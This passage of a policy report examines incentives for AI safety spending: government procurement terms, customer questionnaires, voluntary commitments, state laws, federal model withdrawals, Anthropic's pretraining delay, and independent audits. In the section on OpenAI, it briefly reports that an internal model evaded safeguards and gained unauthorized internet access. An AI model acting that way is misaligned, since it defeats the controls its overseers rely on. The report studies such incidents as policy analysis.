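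The wealth manager St James's Place offers a better comparison because it required all of the more than 2,000 businesses in its network to pass the Plus test, whether they were careful or not. It reported an 80% fall in security incidents, though it had no comparison group and may have improved other things at the same time. Even so, this case comes closest to showing that a buyer can make its suppliers safer by requiring all of them to pass a technical test.

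The American standard has to protect weapons data from foreign spies, so five controls would not be enough for the most sensitive suppliers, though they might be a sensible minimum for a company that makes bolts.

### What AI vendors must show federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-22 covers purchases and applies to new solicitations from around October 2025. It requires agencies to forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and to make sure the agencies can move their data to another supplier. M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI and requires them to test and monitor "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, so vendors have to help with the testing and monitoring.

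President Trump added another condition in July 2025, ordering agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under M-26-04, which OMB issued in December, vendors have to provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad output. Agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results.

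In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed a clause that would require vendors to report AI incidents within 72 hours and to let agencies use their systems for any lawful purpose. A government can therefore use its buying power to remove a developer's safety limits as well as to demand controls.

| Term | What it asks of the vendor | Likely effect on spending |
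|---|---|---|
| No training on government data without permission | Keep the data separate | Pays for storage and access controls that an auditor could inspect |
| Testing and monitoring of high-impact AI | Support the agency's tests | Depends on how hard the agency tests |
| Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Provide a policy, a summary, guidance and a feedback channel | Mostly pays for documents, many of which large developers already publish |
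| Notice of incidents within 72 hours (proposed) | Detect and report problems | Pays for monitoring, unless vendors avoid looking for problems they would have to report |

Precise terms are also easier to enforce. A consultant could check MORSECORP's score of 104, but a vendor's promise of a truth-seeking model contains almost nothing that a court could find false. The False Claims Act therefore gives the vendor little reason to spend money on keeping that promise.

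An agency could fix this by writing a measurable test into the contract. For example, an agency buying a tool that sorts applications for disability benefits could require it to miss no more than 5% of urgent cases in each age group, when tested on old applications the vendor has never seen. The vendor would have to spend whatever it took to meet that limit, but, as with Munich Re's accuracy targets, it would have little reason to fix errors the test didn't cover.

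The phrase "principal basis" also gives agencies some discretion over scope. If officials say they only consult the tool, the agency may decide that it isn't high-impact, as New York employers can decide that a score doesn't outweigh everything else. Here the buyer makes the decision, but both the buyer and the vendor have less work to do if the tool isn't considered high-impact.

These terms may not last. M-25-22 replaced a Biden administration memorandum on the same subject that was about six months old. A vendor that expects the next president to drop the neutrality principles has good reason to comply by producing a document instead of retraining its model. Data separation is a safer investment because private customers want it too.

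### Customers' questionnaires

Private buyers can keep asking for evidence after lawmakers postpone a rule. Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that a vendor of high-risk AI in Europe may hear from a customer long before it hears from a regulator. A bank renewing a contract in March can't wait until December 2027 to find out how its supplier tests for bias. Sharma founded a consultancy, so he has a reason to stress pressure from customers, but American defense contractors' behavior after July fits his argument.

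A questionnaire sustains demand for answers, but not necessarily for controls. Suppose the Lyon company that sells a ranking tool receives 40 questionnaires a year, each asking whether it tests for bias. Testing costs €60,000, and a well-written policy costs €5,000. If all 40 customers accept the policy, the company has no commercial reason to test. If four of them ask for the results, and each brings in €20,000 of profit a year, losing them would cost €80,000, which is more than the cost of testing. Testing to keep those four would also benefit the 36 customers who didn't ask for results.

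A few demanding buyers can therefore improve a product for everyone, provided they have bargaining power and the vendor sells all its customers the same version. A large bank might get to run its own test on the Lyon company's tool, but a small staffing company that rents a model from a frontier developer usually has to accept whatever documents the developer provides. Customers also ask mainly about what could hurt them. A bank will want to know where its data goes, and may care less about the applicants the tool wrongly rejects.

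### Companies that don't need the contract

Purchasing conditions bind only companies that want to sell to the government, and their force depends on how much a company wants the sale. The Ohio shop can go back to making tractor parts. A developer that earns most of its money from consumers and private companies can also give up government sales, or it can build a separate, more secure version for the government and leave its main product unchanged. Contractors already do this on a small scale when they put controlled information on a separate network. The Cyber AB itself did so with an expensive government edition of Microsoft's cloud. This approach protects the government's files but does not necessarily make the rest of the company safer.

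## Safety spending by the largest AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can often do without a government contract or an insurer, and they face few binding American rules on how safe a model must be. They still spend on safety, and in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back the training of new models. Outsiders can see some of these decisions but very little of the spending.

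### What the developers disclose

The most specific figure comes from Anthropic. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute, or processing power, between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

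Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that went to research, 6% would be roughly $600 million for the quarter, or $300 million if half went to serving customers. These amounts leave out salaries, and the 6% comes from one week in July that may have been unusual.

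OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That percentage may apply to only part of OpenAI's compute. If the monitored work uses a tenth of that compute, the overhead is only 2% of the total, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic.

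Anthropic's other statements are less precise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, says Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gives no number. That October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes it to investors, before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company seeking investors has reason to sound like an ordinary business, even if it has reason to stress such sacrifices when it wants public trust.

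None of these figures is a total safety budget in dollars, and none separates the cost of protecting model weights from the cost of ordinary computer security. A total would also depend on what the company counted as safety. Alignment research, for example, tries to make a model follow its users' intentions and human values. Customers pay for a model that follows instructions, so a developer could book much of this research as either safety or product development.

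### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

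The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Main cost of keeping it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers | Experts' time and compute | 35% |
| Share information about risks | Staff time, and secrets that rivals or officials might learn | 53% |
| Protect model weights | Secure systems and slower research | 17% or 23% |
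| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Payments, and staff to check the reports | 34% |
| Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | Engineering | 92% |
| Report capabilities, limits and tests | Writing, plus any tests the company has to run | 64% |
| Research risks to society | Research staff | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Research and education programs | 35% |

The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights. They differ only because Palantir has full marks in the detailed table but is listed in the text among 11 companies with zero.

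The 92% average is misleading because half the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images, yet got full marks for a promise that applied only to such models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

Companies scored worst on some of the promises that cost the most to keep, including securing model weights and testing models. These low scores are partly due to the scoring method, which relies on public evidence. Keeping a promise to publish something creates that evidence, but a company can guard its weights well without saying so publicly, perhaps for good security reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof.

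The comparison is fairer when limited to promises to publish. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations, which cost money to run and may make the product look worse.

Eight companies documented testing by outsiders, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every danger the commitments named. The study's question closest to a measure of budgets was whether companies empowered their trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection scored a point, by showing that such a team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

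The commitments were also vague. The two researchers who scored the companies used the same scoring guide but initially agreed on 76% of the answers, and they blame the wording for much of the disagreement. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company's lawyers can probably find a reading of such vague commitments that suits the company.

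The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership may have helped, but some of the others barely develop models, so several commitments made little sense for them. The scores also can't show whether any company spent more because of its commitments, since nobody scored the companies before they signed.

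None of the 30 questions covers whether a company delayed a model after bad test results. Such a delay may be the most expensive safety measure a developer can take, and the 2023 commitments didn't require it.

### Safety that pays for itself

A developer might invest in safety even if no promise or law requires it, because customers will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents. Tsoy works out how strong this incentive is when one developer sells its model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots.

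The developer first chooses an amount of safety training, *n*. It then negotiates a fee with each deployer, and each deployer decides how much safety training, *k*, to add for its own product. The developer's training fits any one business imperfectly, so it adds only *n*^ρ to each product's safety, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The product's total safety is *s* = *k* + *n*^ρ. Each deployer chooses *k* to minimize

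*Ab*/*s*^β + λ*k*,

the profit it loses through accidents plus the price of its own safety training. Here *b* measures how costly accidents are, β how quickly training reduces them, λ the price of a unit of training, and *A* how strongly the deployer's profit depends on its costs. A deployer that buys any training of its own stops when total safety reaches

*s*\* = (β*Ab*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Because the deployers compete, *A* is higher than it would be if the whole industry were maximizing its joint profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain to the agency but mostly a loss to the other agencies. With *m* deployers whose products are similar to degree γ, *A* exceeds the value that would maximize the whole industry's profit by a factor of

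(2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ).

For seven deployers with fairly similar products (γ = 2/3), the factor is 4. If β = 1, they aim for twice the level of safety that would maximize their joint profit. That is only about 7% more than the best level for companies and consumers together, by a measure that doesn't directly include the harm accidents do to consumers. But fiercer competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also leaves deployers with less profit to protect.

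The developer may spend too little on safety because it can't recover all the money its spending saves deployers. Suppose that if it spends *x* million dollars on safety, its deployers together save 10√*x* million on their own training. The industry would gain most if the developer spent $25 million, which would save the deployers $50 million. But if the developer can recover only half of their savings through its fees, it earns the most by spending $6.25 million. The deployers would be willing to pay it jointly to do more, but each negotiates separately.

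In this example, the developer's spending doesn't make the products safer, because the deployers reduce their own training by the same amount. A rule that made the developer spend a little more would therefore save money without preventing more accidents. Safety improves only once the developer does so much that the deployers have nothing useful to add.

Deployers can't replace every kind of control in this way. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't secure the developer's model weights, so nobody makes up the difference if the developer underinvests in securing them. Tsoy's model also leaves out the catastrophic accidents that worry frontier developers most.

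The model assumes that regulators enforce rules perfectly. If deployers were unsure whether a law would pass, they would respond much as the Denver staffing company did, buying more safety than they would with no law but less than they would if the law were certain to pass.

### State laws on frontier models

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law that starts at the same time. It will be the first state law to require yearly independent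 audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws leave companies less discretion over whether they are covered than New York City's hiring law does, because a developer knows its revenue, while an employer can argue about how much weight it gives a score. The main uncertainty is how good a framework has to be, so the standard is vague. Companies that must publish a framework also benefit from having something to write about, and a thin framework costs much less than a secure data center.

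The fines are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter. Any effect on spending will have to come mostly from what customers, journalists and courts learn from the published documents and incident reports.

The rules are also somewhat uncertain. Congress may limit state AI laws, a step Washington has long debated, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A developer that expects Congress to override the Illinois audits has less reason to prepare for them.

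### Federal access and the withdrawn models

Federal policy is harder for developers to plan for. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

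Developers can't be sure whether the framework is really voluntary, what a model has to do to satisfy officials, or when officials will act against one that doesn't. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

The withdrawal showed that the government can impose a far larger penalty than any of the state fines. It lasted twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Such a penalty can encourage safety spending only if developers know how to avoid it.

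Suppose a developer earns $50 million a day from a new model and sees a 10% chance that officials will withdraw it for 20 days. Its expected loss is $100 million. If $30 million of extra testing would halve that chance, the testing would save an expected $50 million, more than it costs. But if the developer doesn't know what officials are looking for, it might expect the same testing to lower the chance only to 8%. The expected saving would then be $20 million, less than the testing costs, and the developer would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

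### The lawsuit over slowing down

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI research. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown across the industry, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day.

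On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In its report on the suit, the Associated Press noted that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

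Antitrust law is old, but how it applies to safety agreements between developers is unclear. This ambiguity makes joint delays riskier, and delaying is the measure a developer is least likely to take alone. It doesn't stop a developer from hiring more security engineers.

Suppose a six-week delay would cost a developer $600 million if it acted alone but $100 million if its rivals waited too, because fewer customers would switch. If the developer values the extra safety at $300 million, it won't delay alone but would join a lawful agreement to delay. If it sees a 10% chance that a court will order it to pay $3 billion for joining, the expected cost of joining rises to $400 million and it stays out. Clear guidance from regulators could change that decision without anyone spending more on safety research.

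### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it too was delaying a model. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei (2026) said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he announced the delay, also proposed federal legislation and described other steps the company was taking voluntarily.

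Besides delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It had already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security, and it was moving more than 100 others. It will not use any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training.

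These measures probably cost more than publishing a framework, but the cost is hard to estimate. If each of 100 engineers cost $2 million a year, their pay would equal about two days of the company's compute spending. Losing their work on new models could matter much more. The delay also frees the company's computers for other work, and Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research will recover some of the lost time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its compute to later stages of their training anyway, which outsiders can't rule out.

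Forecasters expect Anthropic's 14-day delay to have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay would postpone dangerous AI by two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the delay throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

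Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their result isn't independent support for Lifland's because both come from the AI Futures Project model.

A short delay could still be worthwhile. The forecasts estimate how much later dangerous systems would arrive, but Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training began. If six weeks of work prevented thieves from copying the weights, that benefit would depend little on whether dangerous systems arrived two or three days later. Nobody outside the company has yet published evidence on how much security improved.

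### Why a company would delay without a rule

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes its safety spending to its mission and to the example it hopes to set. He describes a "race to the top" in which job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which pushes those companies to copy it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible for hiring, since a few hundred researchers can choose among all the leading developers. But Amodei is describing his own company, and he gives no figures for how often rivals responded.

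Reputation was a more immediate concern. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition that had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Shareholders didn't obviously punish the company for slowing down, since its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They may have welcomed the caution, or they may have been relieved that no incident had occurred, because alarming rumors had spread over the weekend about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

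An incident at least partly motivated OpenAI's safety spending. Lotz reports that in September the company delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model evaded safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. A developer whose safeguards have failed has good reason to spend more, even if the law doesn't require it.

The prospect of a law may also have played a part. Anthropic announced its delay and outlined the bill it wants about a month before a new Congress was due to take office. Unlike the chemical industry, whose voluntary program was meant to avert new laws, Amodei is asking for one. A law would also help Anthropic commercially if it made rivals take on costs that Anthropic had already accepted.

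Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, but Anthropic has accepted 14 days for itself. The difference gives a rough idea of how much a rule would change. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it leaves him almost speechless. It is also roughly what one would expect from a company that cares about safety but fears losing its lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its October filing that pacing beyond outside evaluators would have to apply to the whole industry. By that standard, its November measures went further than it had led investors to expect.

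### Whether audits could reward safety spending

An investor who wanted to reward the safer developer would struggle to identify it from the developers' own statements. Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits that would cover a developer's whole organization, including its security and the models it uses only internally. They recommend that the leading developers soon accept the second of their four levels of assurance, at which auditors would have more access to private information and rely less on the company's word. At the two highest levels, auditors could begin to rule out serious deception, but no one yet knows how to carry out such audits.

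Auditors with access have already reported some problems. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

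METR also can't punish anyone, and unlike the nuclear industry's inspectors, it has no regulator to call on. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of such monitoring with bank supervision, because bank supervisors can rely on serious government penalties. The Information reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies are planning to launch a standards body without government oversight, which could have the same weakness.

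To give audits consequences, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require them before buying AI for sensitive uses, and that insurers could rely on the results. The group also wants a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Some of the coauthors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from this demand. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise, a reasonable fear after Sarbanes-Oxley.

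A different proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would make the spending itself visible by having companies log every computing job, classify it and publish audited totals. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to confirm that a company had cut its research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%, as in their example, but it would be much less useful for checking a safety share that is itself only 6%.

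Publishing the share could also encourage relabeling. Suppose a developer uses 6% of its research compute for safety and another 9% to train its model to follow instructions. It could call all of this alignment and report 15% without changing its research, and customers who rewarded the higher number would get no additional safety work.

Auditors could avoid this problem by testing controls instead of adding up budgets. For example, they could hire a skilled team to try to steal a developer's model weights. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, and developers can't yet know how demanding the first auditors will be. But a developer that expects this kind of test has a reason to start rebuilding its data centers now, because it couldn't do that in the month before an audit.
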